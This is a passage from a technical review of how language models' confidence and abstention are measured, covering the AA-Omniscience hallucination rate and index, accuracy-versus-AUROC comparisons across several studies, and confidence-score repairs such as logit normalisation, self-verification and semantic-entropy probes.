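Part of this disagreement comes from how Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so each model has a different denominator. Claude Fable 5.1, the newer model, gave wrong answers to 24% of all questions and Claude 4.1 Opus to 31%, but Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is 73% and Opus's is 49%. Fable 5.1 has the worse rate because it left far fewer questions unanswered. The hallucination rate would mislead someone choosing a model to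 minimise false statements on questions like these.

The name can also be misread. GPT-5.5 has a rate of 86%, but it was wrong on 37% of all questions, or about 39% of those it answered. As bb.lv pointed out, the rate does not mean that the model made things up in 86% of its answers.

The hallucination rate does not measure separation either. A model can get a low rate by recognising which questions it would get wrong, or by declining a large share of all questions, including many it could have answered. The questions it fails to get right include some that it declined but would have answered correctly, and nobody can count these because the model gave no answer to grade.

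In August 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's board was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. Models of that size can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all of them. A one-billion-parameter model also ranked first on the September board.

The index has a milder version of this problem. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no model came close to refusing everything. The lowest attempt rate was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. They suggest a penalty of 0.5 as a possible remedy. At that penalty, the four models from November 2025 in the table would all score above 0, and Opus would still lead, with about 20 points. As models have improved, the problem has become less serious at the top of the ranking,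 where a model now needs a net score of about 50 to compete.

Refusing every question would have been a better strategy in the Intelligence Index, a broader Artificial Analysis ranking that combines this test with others. VentureBeat reported that version 4 of that index, in January 2026, gave 6.25% of the weight to accuracy and another 6.25% to 100% minus the hallucination rate. A model that refused every question would have earned 6.25 points from this test. Gemini 3 Pro, which led the Omniscience Index at the time, earned about 4.1, with 3.4 for its accuracy and 0.7 for its hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis has since changed the weights to 10% for accuracy and 5% for the hallucination rate. With the new weights, a model that refused every question would earn 5 points, and Gemini 3 Pro would earn about 6 for the same results.

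### How the test affects the ranking

How closely the index follows accuracy also depends on how hard the questions are. Under the formula above, cutting a model's hallucination rate by 10 percentage points adds about 6 points to its index if its accuracy is 39%, but only about 3 if its accuracy is 68%. Artificial Analysis tested candidate questions on models from several companies and used the results to make the final set hard enough. At launch, almost every model was wrong more often than it was right, which gave cautious models an advantage. The index would probably rank the same models closer to their order of accuracy if the test were easier.

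OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the original questions. Jackson and colleagues warn that the wording may favor models from GPT-5's family. Such an advantage might have raised GPT-5's accuracy, but it can't explain why Opus beat GPT-5 on the index.

Scores also depend on which model grades the replies. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grading models in August and reported slightly higher scores on the tests it had updated. Fable 5's index was 40 in June and 43 in August. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gave the new model's hallucination rate as 50%. The rate calculated from its accuracy and index on the August leaderboard is about 62%. The new grading models may account for both changes. If so, the way a grader treats borderline replies can shift the index by a few points and the hallucination rate by about ten.

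The choice of questions adds some chance variation to the scores. With 3,000 questions, the standard error of Fable 5.1's net score on version 1.1 is about 1.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5, which was second with 48, beat it by only 2 points, which could easily be luck. Carbon's 8-point lead over Fable 5.1 is too large for that. The ranking changes little on a different sample of similar questions. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the questions it has published and on those it keeps private.

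The leader can still differ by subject. At launch, Opus had the best index in law, software engineering and the humanities, but Grok 4 led in health and in science, and GPT-5.1 led in business. Grok 4 Fast was 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

Some entries also combine the answers of more than one model. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with a mechanism that sends Claude Opus 4.8 the questions flagged as a safety risk. It did so in about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The results describe the service a customer would get, but they measure Fable 5 itself less exactly.

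A more basic limitation is that every model gets the same prompt, which does not state the penalty. At L = 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident, but the prompt states only that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, which is true for any penalty above zero. A model that answers at 30% confidence and one that answers only at 90% could both be following this instruction. The index therefore partly measures how close a model's usual threshold for answering is to 50%.

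It also means the board has only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve. Fable 5.1 answered about 90% of the questions and Carbon about 63%. An operator could bring Fable 5.1 down to Carbon's coverage by withholding its least confident answers, 27 for every hundred questions. To match Carbon's error rate, at least 17 of those 27 would have to be wrong, although only about a quarter of Fable 5.1's answers are wrong overall. AA-Omniscience can't show whether Fable 5.1's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones that well, because it collects no confidence scores.

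## Comparisons of how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Unlike AA-Omniscience, some studies collect a confidence score with every answer, from as many as 80 models, so we can compare accuracy with AUROC directly. On multiple-choice exams, more accurate models usually have higher AUROC, largely because the weakest models' confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Among the leading models, accuracy and AUROC are weakly related or unrelated.

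### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 models from seven families on questions Cacioli designed. After each answer, the model had to say whether it would keep or withdraw the answer, and whether it would bet on being right. The main analysis uses the keep-or-withdraw choice on 452 two-option questions about attention, learning, social cognition and similar skills.

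With a yes-or-no score like this one, AUROC is (1 + share of right answers kept − share of wrong answers kept) / 2. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 81% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.70, the best in the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96% of both, so its AUROC is 0.50 and its choices gave no information about which answers were wrong.

The table shows eight of the models. The last two columns are calculated from Cacioli's published rates, with ties broken at random for accuracy at 70% coverage.

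| Model | Errors | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy at 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 20 | 95.6% | 0.60 | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22 | 95.1% | 0.53 | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 94.7% | 0.50 | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 93.8% | 0.63 | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 92.9% | 0.62 | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 89.6% | 0.70 | 94.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65 | 85.6% | 0.63 | 89.9% |
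| Gemma 3 1B | 138 | 69.5% | 0.55 | 72.4% |

The same calculation for the full set, excluding DeepSeek-R1 because it made too few errors to compute an AUROC, gives a rank correlation of about −0.15 between accuracy and AUROC across 19 models. The rank correlation between accuracy and accuracy at 70% coverage is about 0.93 across all 20. So accuracy is almost useless for predicting which model's confidence best separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but it predicts very well which model makes the fewest errors after withholding 30% of its answers.

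The second correlation is high partly because of how it is calculated. It would be exactly 1 if every model's confidence were useless, and it falls only if confidence helps some models more than others. Here, withholding 30% of the answers raised accuracy by only 0 to 5 percentage points, while the models' accuracies ranged from 69.5% to 98.7%. Haiku gained the most, rising from 14th place to 8th.

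The correlation of −0.15 is too uncertain to show that there is no link. For 19 independent models, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.6 to 0.3, and these models are not independent. The four Gemini models, for example, were all accurate and kept most of their wrong answers. Without them, the correlation is 0.23. The individual AUROCs are also imprecise, since half the models made fewer than 35 errors. GPT-5.4's AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.73.

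The two-option format adds more noise. A blind guess is right half the time, so a model that correctly withdraws its guesses also withdraws many right answers, which lowers its AUROC.

### The declined questions that made DeepSeek-R1 look inverted

An earlier version of this study, *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, used 524 questions and combined the two choices into a four-level score, from 0 (withdrawn and not bet on) to 3 (kept and bet on). In that version DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.03, so its wrong answers almost always had higher confidence than its right ones. Its accuracy fell to 55.1% at 30% coverage and 11.3% at 10%.

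In November 2026 Cacioli withdrew that result because the collapsing risk-coverage curve was an artefact of the scoring. R1 had declined 71 of the 72 questions that asked for a written answer. The testing software recorded each decline as an answer that R1 had kept and bet on, and the grader marked it wrong. These declines made up 71 of R1's 77 errors. Without those 72 questions, R1 is the most accurate of the 20 models instead of the 18th, and its accuracy stays near 98% as coverage falls.

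Cacioli dropped the written questions for all models because the grading was also unreliable. The grader compared strings of characters, so it marked "H₂O" wrong for not matching "H2O". Of the 168 answers it marked wrong, 83 were right by one count and 73 by a stricter one.

The correction hardly changes the correlations. The earlier table gives correlations with accuracy of 0.01 for AUROC and 0.91 for accuracy at 70% coverage. Without R1, they are −0.14 and 0.89.

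R1's behaviour is still strange in the corrected data. It withdrew 422 of its 446 right answers, along with all six wrong ones. It may have misread the question. For 37% of its right answers, it both withdrew the answer and bet that it was right. Gemma 3 1B had the next highest rate of this contradiction, at 17%, and it was rare in the other models. Using R1's withdrawals as a filter would have discarded almost all of its answers, although they were the most accurate in the study.

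### Stated confidence on an academic exam

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models up to 1,500 four-option questions each from MMLU. The models stated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The published error counts and AUROCs give a rank correlation of about 0.77 between accuracy and AUROC.

For the 20 models that took both tests, the correlation on MMLU is even higher, at about 0.82, so the choice of models does not explain the disagreement with the first study. The models' AUROCs on the two tests had a rank correlation of 0.00. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose choices did not separate right answers from wrong ones in the first test, had an AUROC of 0.77 on MMLU. Gemma 3 12B's AUROC fell from 0.63 in the first test to 0.51 on MMLU.

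The two tests use different questions and different ways of asking for confidence, so it is unclear which difference caused the change. Chance in the choice of MMLU questions is not the main reason, because when the same 20 models answered a second, mostly different set of MMLU questions, their AUROCs on the two sets correlated at 0.88. A ranking by separation can therefore be stable for one kind of test and one way of asking for confidence, but differ for another kind of test asked another way.

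A much narrower test gave different results again. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify an answer written by a seventeen-year-old and to state their confidence. Only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when it was right, and the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was just 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. The models' average confidence ranged from 62 to 88, so applying one confidence threshold to all six would mostly have selected answers from the more confident models rather than right answers.

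### Why the link is weaker among the best models

The weakest models account for much of the correlation on MMLU. Gemma 3 1B was right on 39% of the questions and gave a confidence of 100 on 96% of them, so its AUROC was 0.50. The other three Gemma 3 models had accuracies from 59% to 79% and AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.57. Any reasonably capable model beats all four Gemma models on both measures.

Among the 18 models with accuracy above 90%, the rank correlation falls to 0.39, a value that could be due to chance with so few models. Eight of the 18 are Anthropic's, and most of those do well on both measures. Among the other ten, the correlation is only 0.18. Narrowing the range of accuracies weakens almost any correlation, but someone choosing between leading models is choosing within this narrow range.

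Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy of all 33 models, with 73 errors in 1,500 questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 was practically tied with 74. Accuracy alone would not show the main difference between them, which was in AUROC. Opus had the best AUROC in the study, 0.81, and Flash was 15th with 0.73.

We can rank the models by performance with abstention by calculating AUGRC from their accuracies and AUROCs. This ranking has a rank correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy ranking across all 33 models and 0.90 among the 18 most accurate. Part of this agreement arises because AUGRC depends partly on accuracy, as does accuracy at 70% coverage.

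Some models still change places when they may abstain. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 89.5% of the questions correctly, and GPT-oss-20B, a small open model from the same company, answered 88.1%. But GPT-oss-20B had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.65 for GPT-5.4, which gives it the better AUGRC (0.029 against 0.038; lower is better).

### How accuracy and separation can rise together

Cacioli compared older and newer models on the same questions to find out why AUROC improved. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, accuracy rose from 79% to 94% and AUROC from 0.57 to 0.77. AUROC rose mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the 321 questions that the older one had gotten wrong with a confidence of at least 70. The newer model was no better at giving low confidence to the errors it still made.

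Accuracy barely changed between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, from 94.3% to 94.7%, but AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80. When Opus 4.5 repeated the older model's confident errors, its average confidence was 81, compared with 89 for Opus 4.1. An accuracy ranking would barely reflect this improvement.

Higher accuracy does not automatically raise AUROC, though. The same study divided MMLU into six groups of subjects and found almost no correlation (0.01) between accuracy and AUROC across the groups within a given model. Applied subjects such as law, medicine and accounting had the lowest average accuracy, 83%, and the highest average AUROC, 0.75. The link between accuracy and AUROC on MMLU is therefore between models, and it probably reflects general differences in how developers build and train them, which affect both measures.

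### Larger comparisons

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) found that average accuracy and average AUROC were strongly correlated across 14 older chat models. The Pearson correlation was 0.83 when the confidence score was the probability of the chosen answer, and 0.91 when it was the raw score that the model turns into that probability. The probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in 99 of 100 tests for the ten most accurate models, but in only 20 of 40 for the other four. Weak models therefore probably account for a good part of the correlation here too.

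The largest comparison, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam than MMLU. It took three confidence scores from each reply: the number the model stated, its token probabilities, and how much it hedged with words like "probably", as judged by another model. The table gives rank correlations between accuracy and AUROC, calculated from the paper's results for 77 of the models. Token probabilities were available for only 67 of these.

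| Confidence score | All models | Models above 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.82 | −0.06 (18 models) |
| Token probability | 0.72 | 0.07 (14 models) |
| Hedging words | −0.02 | −0.07 (18 models) |

The pattern is the same as on MMLU, except that accuracy and AUROC are not linked at all among the best models. This is clearest in the stated-number row, where models near the bottom in accuracy, such as Qwen3-0.6B, have AUROCs close to 0.5, while those above 75% accuracy mostly have AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.79, in no particular order.

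Accuracy shows no link with how well a model's hedging words separate its right answers from its wrong ones, even across the full range of models, but this is partly an artefact. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions. The judge scored those replies as very uncertain, and many of them were also wrong. Qwen3-0.6B therefore got an AUROC of 0.76 with 25% accuracy, while the far more accurate Qwen3-32B got 0.71. Flagging such replies can be useful to an operator, but it does not show that the small model expressed more doubt when it was wrong.

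Tao and colleagues conclude that high accuracy does not guarantee reliable confidence, and their data support this for the leading models. Their main example, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, is weaker evidence because they report two different accuracies for it. They describe it as only moderately accurate, at 67%, with excellent confidence scores, but their full results list its accuracy as 88%, which would make it one of the most accurate models in the study. They dropped an average of 17% of replies because they could not extract an answer or a confidence score, and they may have counted such replies differently in the two figures. If so, the model's place in the accuracy ranking depends on whether a missing answer counts as an error.

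Dropping replies could also distort the correlations among the best models. Phi-4-reasoning has the highest accuracy in the full results (91.5%) and an AUROC of only 0.58 for stated confidence. But leaving out both Phi-4 reasoning models only changes the correlation for stated confidence from −0.06 to 0.14.

### Calibration error is a different comparison

Ranking models by calibration error may largely repeat their accuracy ranking. In Tao and colleagues' results, the rank correlation between accuracy and the calibration error of confidence stated as a number is about −0.98, so the more accurate models are almost always better calibrated. This is because nearly all the models state a similar, high confidence. If a model claims about 92% on average whatever the question, its calibration error is roughly 92% minus its accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B had an accuracy of 25% and a calibration error of 66%,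 which add up to 91%. For GPT-4o the figures were 72.6% and 20.8%, which add up to 93.4%. GPT-4o's calibration error was lower because it got more questions right, while its stated confidence was nearly the same.

With other confidence scores, the relationship can disappear or reverse. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* found no significant correlation between accuracy and the calibration error of answer probabilities. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) found that more accurate models had higher calibration error (average correlation 0.76). It also found almost no relationship between calibration error and AUROC across models (average correlation −0.15). Readers of a leaderboard that lists calibration error beside accuracy therefore cannot tell from it which model's confidence would be best for deciding which answers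 to withhold.

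## Experiments that replace the confidence score and keep the answers

A model's confidence score can be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones because the model contains little information about which of its answers are wrong, or because the score makes poor use of that information. To distinguish these causes, researchers can keep every answer, and therefore the accuracy, and calculate confidence in a different way. If separation improves, the old score was making poor use of the information. If it doesn't, the model may still contain the information, since another score might work better.

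Replacing the confidence scores of image classifiers made their selective ranking almost identical to their accuracy ranking. A new score has helped some language models a great deal but made others worse.

### Image classifiers with a faulty score

In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared 523 classifiers on ImageNet. Their main confidence score was the largest softmax probability. Softmax turns a network's raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. One vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a series of patches, reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images it was most confident about. EfficientNet-V2-XL, the accurate classifier in the earlier example, could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage.

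In some network families, larger and more accurate networks had higher AUROC, but in others they had lower AUROC. Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs, improved AUROC more than any other training method in the study. These results suggest that separation depends on the network in ways an accuracy ranking would miss. Galil and colleagues also found that temperature scaling, which changes the confidence scores but not the answers, consistently raised AUROC, so poor separation was at least partly due to the scores.

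Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *Improving selective classification performance of deep neural networks through post-hoc logit normalization*, argued that the scores were most of the problem. They took 84 trained ImageNet classifiers, used 5,000 labelled images to tune a new score for each, and tested it on another 45,000. The revised version of 2024, retitled *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, recommends the following method:

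1. Take the network's 1,000 logits for an image, one for each possible label.
2. Subtract their average from each of them.
3. Calculate their *p*-norm, a measure of their overall size: raise the absolute value of each to the power *p*, add up the results and take the *p*-th root.
4. Divide every logit by this norm.
5. Use the largest result as the confidence score.

To choose *p*, they tried small whole numbers on the tuning images and kept the one with the best selective performance, which was usually 5 or 6. If no value gave a worthwhile gain, they kept the softmax score. The method divides all of an image's logits by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest and the network's label doesn't change.

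Suppose a network gives one image a logit of 7 for "zebra" and 0 for the other 999 labels. It gives a second image 10 for "wolf", 9 for "husky" and 0 for the rest. Softmax gives "wolf" a probability of 71% and "zebra" only 52%, because the 999 other labels get about 0.05% each. The wolf image therefore ranks higher, even though only "wolf" has a close rival. With *p* = 5, "zebra" scores 1.00 and "wolf" 0.91, which reverses the order.

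### Accuracy and selective performance after the repair

The new score improved selective performance for most of the 84 classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL, which had never reached a 2% error rate, now reached it while answering for 55.3% of the images. ViT-B/32-SAM, the less accurate network that beat it in the earlier example, reached that rate while answering for 36.2%.

The table shows four of the classifiers. The last column uses the new score where it helped and the softmax score elsewhere.

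| Classifier | Accuracy | AURC, softmax score | AURC, best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 0.070 | 0.034 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | 82.8% | 0.081 | 0.041 |
| DenseNet-201 | 76.9% | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 0.077 | 0.077 |

With softmax scores, DenseNet-201 had a better AURC than EfficientNet-V2-XL despite being almost nine percentage points less accurate, and ResNeXt-101 came last. With the best confidence scores, the order by AURC matched the order by accuracy.

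In the first version of the paper, which passed the normalised logits through softmax again, the rank correlation between accuracy and AURC across all 84 networks rose from 0.917 before the repair to 0.999 after it (ignoring the minus sign). The correlation was already high because the networks' accuracies ranged from 57% to 89%, and AURC depends partly on accuracy. The change in AUROC is therefore stronger evidence that the networks had become alike in separation. EfficientNet-V2-XL started with an AUROC of 0.77, but after the repair every network was between 0.84 and 0.89. The more accurate networks still had slightly higher AUROCs.

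A few reversals remained, but only between networks less than a percentage point apart in accuracy. For example, ViT-L/32 was slightly less accurate than DenseNet-161 (77.0% against 77.1%) but had a slightly lower, and therefore better, AURC (0.063 against 0.066). For these image classifiers, accuracy was almost enough to predict the selective ranking, provided that each one had a good confidence score.

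### What was wrong with the softmax scores

Cattelan and Silva found that the networks that gained most from the new score were usually *under*confident, though they had first expected the score to work by reducing overconfidence. These networks were underconfident because softmax gave too much of the total probability to hundreds of very unlikely labels. In EfficientNet-B3, the labels ranked 100th and below together had about twice as much influence on the softmax score as the second-ranked label, but only about 2% as much influence on the new score.

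Much simpler scores also fixed most of the problem. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, using the gap between the two largest logits, which needs no tuning, raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the full method. Standard temperature scaling, which aims at good calibration, raised it only to 0.81, although it cut the average calibration error of the 84 networks from 13% to 3%. Correcting calibration alone would therefore still have left EfficientNet-V2-XL underrated.

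The method kept about 98% of its average gain when tuned on 500 labeled images instead of 5,000. The new score therefore probably learned little about the images from the labels and mostly used information already in the logits.

The repair also helped on corrupted images. ImageNet-C contains versions of the ImageNet test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. At the worst level, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, fell from 80.9% to 27.1%. To regain 80.9% accuracy on the images it answered, it could answer only 9.1% of all the images with the softmax score, or 15.6% with the score from the first version of the paper. That score had been tuned only on clean images. The revised version concludes that corruption worsens selective performance no more than the loss of accuracy would predict. These coverages assume that the operator can reset the threshold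 for the corrupted images. Keeping the old threshold could let through many more errors.

### Seven scores for three early language models

Yoshikawa and Okazaki (2023), in *Selective-LAMA*, ran a similar experiment on three early language models, BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base. The models filled in the blank in sentences such as "The capital of Albania is ___", and the researchers took the most probable word as the answer. They then compared seven confidence scores for the same answers, including the probability of the chosen word, its lead over the second most probable word, and the average probability when parts of the network were randomly switched off.

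The probability of the chosen word did well throughout, but the best score depended on the model and the questions. On T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikipedia, the best score for BERT-base was the chosen word's lead over the second-ranked word. For RoBERTa-base, it was how much the probability of the answer changed when the subject of the sentence was hidden. No single score was best for all three models, whereas normalising the logits had suited most of the image classifiers.

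BERT-base also had very different selective performance on two sets of questions with similar accuracy. When asked for capitals, it was right 62% of the time and had an AURC of 0.12. When asked what language a person used, it was right 65% of the time, but its AURC was 0.28, more than twice as bad. English made up 39% of its answers to the language questions, and the five most frequent answers made up 78%. Many of its right answers may have been lucky guesses based on how common each language is. For example, one of its most confident answers was "Arabic" for Muhammad Ali.

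A new score can help only if the model contains information that distinguishes such a guess from an answer it has learned. Yoshikawa and Okazaki's results show that a high share of right answers doesn't guarantee that the model has this information, but they don't show whether BERT-base had it.

### Asking a model to check its own answers

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, published in May 2026, compares confidence scores for five small open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. Each model's answer was the option whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, and the original confidence score was the probability derived from that average. Self-verification replaced this score with P(True), the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer being correct. The answers didn't change,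 so the accuracies stayed the same.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC AUROC, original | ARC AUROC, self-verification | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA AUROC, original | TruthfulQA AUROC, self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 60% | 0.56 | 0.89 | 53% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Phi-2 | 53% | 0.55 | 0.76 | 47% | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 49% | 0.56 | 0.77 | 44% | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 28% | 0.48 | 0.53 | 27% | 0.56 | 0.36 |
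| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 28% | 0.51 | 0.46 | 40% | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The improvement for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge is similarly large to the one for EfficientNet-V2-XL. With the original score, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions if its error rate on them had to stay within 10%. With self-verification, this rose to 46.3%. The original score alone would have made the model's confidence look nearly useless.

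On TruthfulQA, self-verification helped Qwen-7B much less, and it made three of the other four models worse. TinyLlama was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The wording of the check also mattered. Asking Qwen-1.5B to audit the answer gave an AUROC of 0.62 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.55 for the standard wording.

If we use the better of each model's two confidence scores in the table, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC rises from 0.6 to 0.9 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.1 to 0.6 on TruthfulQA. This is weak evidence that poor confidence scores obscured a link between a model's accuracy and how well it separates its right answers from its wrong ones. There are only five models, and we chose the better scores on the same questions we used to calculate the correlation. On TruthfulQA, the middle three models' best AUROCs are also within 0.006 of one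 another.

Replacing the score also widened the spread of AUROCs, whereas it had narrowed the spread for the image classifiers. On ARC-Challenge, all five models started between 0.48 and 0.56. With the better score for each model, they ranged from 0.51 to 0.89. The two models that stayed near 0.5 also had accuracy close to chance on the four-option questions, so they had few answers better than guesses for a score to separate from the rest.

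### The choice of a simple score

Summing the log-probabilities of an option's tokens, instead of averaging them, gives a simpler score than self-verification and doesn't require asking the model a second question. On TruthfulQA, this score gave Qwen-7B an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for self-verification. At a 10% error rate, it allowed the model to answer 11.8% of the questions, compared with 0.3% for self-verification.

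However, the total log-probability also chose the answers, and it could choose different ones from the average. The comparison therefore mixes a change in the confidence score with a change in the answers. With Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, for example, self-verification had the better AUROC (0.76 against 0.69), but the total log-probability had the better AURC (0.23 against 0.28). The most likely explanation is that the total log-probability chose more accurate answers. An operator may be happy with either kind of improvement, but we have to keep the answers the same to tell whether the confidence score was at fault.

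The choice of measure can also change which confidence score looks best. In one set of results in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a score based on the average token probability had an AUROC of 0.71 and an AURC of 0.70. BSDetector, which combines agreement between repeated answers with the model's own assessment, had a slightly better AUROC, 0.72, but a worse AURC, 0.74. An evaluator who wanted to use the best confidence score for each model would first have to choose a measure.

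### When a model is consistently wrong

The scores so far come from a single answer, but an evaluator can also compute one from several answers to the same question. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Higher entropy means lower confidence. The entropy of ten answers is 0 if they all mean the same thing, and about 0.69 if five mean one thing and five mean another.

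Entropy scores fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Many of the answers from Qwen3 4B, a small open model, had an entropy of zero, and no threshold can separate the right ones among them from the wrong ones. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, filtering by entropy could not get the error rate of Ministral 8B, another small model, below 15% without rejecting almost every answer. EfficientNet-V2-XL had the same problem with its softmax score.

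Phillips and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations after the question to predict whether its answer will be right. The table gives the AUROC of each score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
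| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The probe gave different scores to answers with zero entropy, and it often scored the wrong ones as riskier. So Qwen's activations contained information about its consistent errors that was not reflected in the entropy score. Combining the two scores generally improved selective performance, including Ministral's error rate at low coverage. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest of the three tests.

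But when each model uses the better of its two confidence scores, the four models' AUROCs on TriviaQA still range from 0.75 to 0.89, as wide a range as with semantic entropy alone. Gemma's scores separate correct from incorrect answers much less well than Llama's or Qwen's. A score better than either of these two might narrow the range.

The probe also learns a whole set of weights from labelled questions, whereas Cattelan and Silva's repair for image classifiers used labelled examples to choose one number. The probe's success therefore depends partly on how many suitable examples the evaluator has. A ranking based on probes would compare models together with their probes, and a model could do well because its probe was trained on questions especially similar to the test.

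### Obstacles to the same repair for language models

An image classifier has one logit for each label in a fixed list, but a language model that writes freely has no such list. Suppose it gives a 50% probability to "Paris", 40% to "It is Paris" and 10% to "Lyon". The most probable wording has a probability of only 50%, although the two wordings that answer Paris total 90%. Normalising the logits of each token would not fix this, because they score possible next tokens, not complete answers.

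*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the probability of a whole written answer as poorly calibrated and instead uses multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, for which token probabilities work better. The evaluator again has a short list of options, but the confidence depends on an additional question and its wording, as the results for self-verification show.

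Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of wording, but logit normalisation probably has less to correct in them. The problem in the image classifiers was that hundreds of unlikely labels took probability away from the likely ones. With four options, at most two besides the answer and its closest rival can do this.

Free-text answers are also harder to grade. Exact matching can mark right answers wrong, as happened with Cacioli's written questions. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) found that tuning with exact matches led to a rule that withheld too many answers. It instead uses textual entailment, which checks whether the meaning of one text follows from another. Tuning a confidence score against faulty grades could make it track whether an answer uses the preferred wording instead of whether it is correct.

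Logits are also unavailable for many commercial models. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) takes confidence from another model for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, whose probabilities were not available at the time. This can give an operator a useful filter, but in a ranking, the second model would be partly responsible for good separation. Stated confidence and repeated answers are available from almost any model, but they don't give an evaluator the logits that the image repair used.

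### Whether the rankings converge

Nobody appears to have shown that accuracy and selective rankings converge across many language models when each model uses its best confidence score. Tao and colleagues come closest in scale, with 80 models, but they applied three scores in the same way to every model for which they were available, without tuning one for each. They also left out scores based on repeated answers, because of the computation they require, and scores based on internal activations, because operators often cannot access those activations. Hedging words gave the best separation on average, but they may not have been the best score for each model.

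*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tests more kinds of confidence score on 16 models, from raw log-probabilities to combinations of several prompts. It compares models that fill in blanks, like BERT, with models that write text from left to right, like today's chatbots. The fill-in-the-blank models had competitive accuracy, but their confidence matched their correctness less well. This suggests that some differences between models remain when the score changes, although much of the comparison concerns calibration, not separation.

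The evidence that poor confidence scores cause the rankings to disagree is therefore strong for ImageNet classifiers but inconclusive for language models. Qwen-7B's result on ARC-Challenge shows that a bad score can make a language model look far worse at selective answering than it is. The keep-or-withdraw question may therefore partly explain why the 20-model comparison found no link between accuracy and AUROC. But even with the better of two scores, the small language models still differ from one another much more than the repaired image classifiers do.

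A convincing test would need many language models with similar accuracy, a separate set of questions for choosing each model's confidence score, and new questions for the final ranking. If the AUROCs fell within a narrow range, accuracy would be nearly enough to predict which model performs best with an outside threshold. Accuracy would still not predict the ranking on a test like AA-Omniscience, where models abstain in their own words and the evaluator has no confidence score to replace.

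## Experiments that state the penalty or train models to abstain

A model that abstains in its own words can get a poor penalty score because it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, or because it can but guesses anyway. Researchers have tried to change this second behavior by stating in the question how the test scores errors and abstentions (an open rubric), or by training the model with rewards that are higher for abstentions than for errors. If the accuracy and penalty rankings agree more closely after such a change, guessing was part of the reason they disagreed.

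### How benchmarks reward guessing

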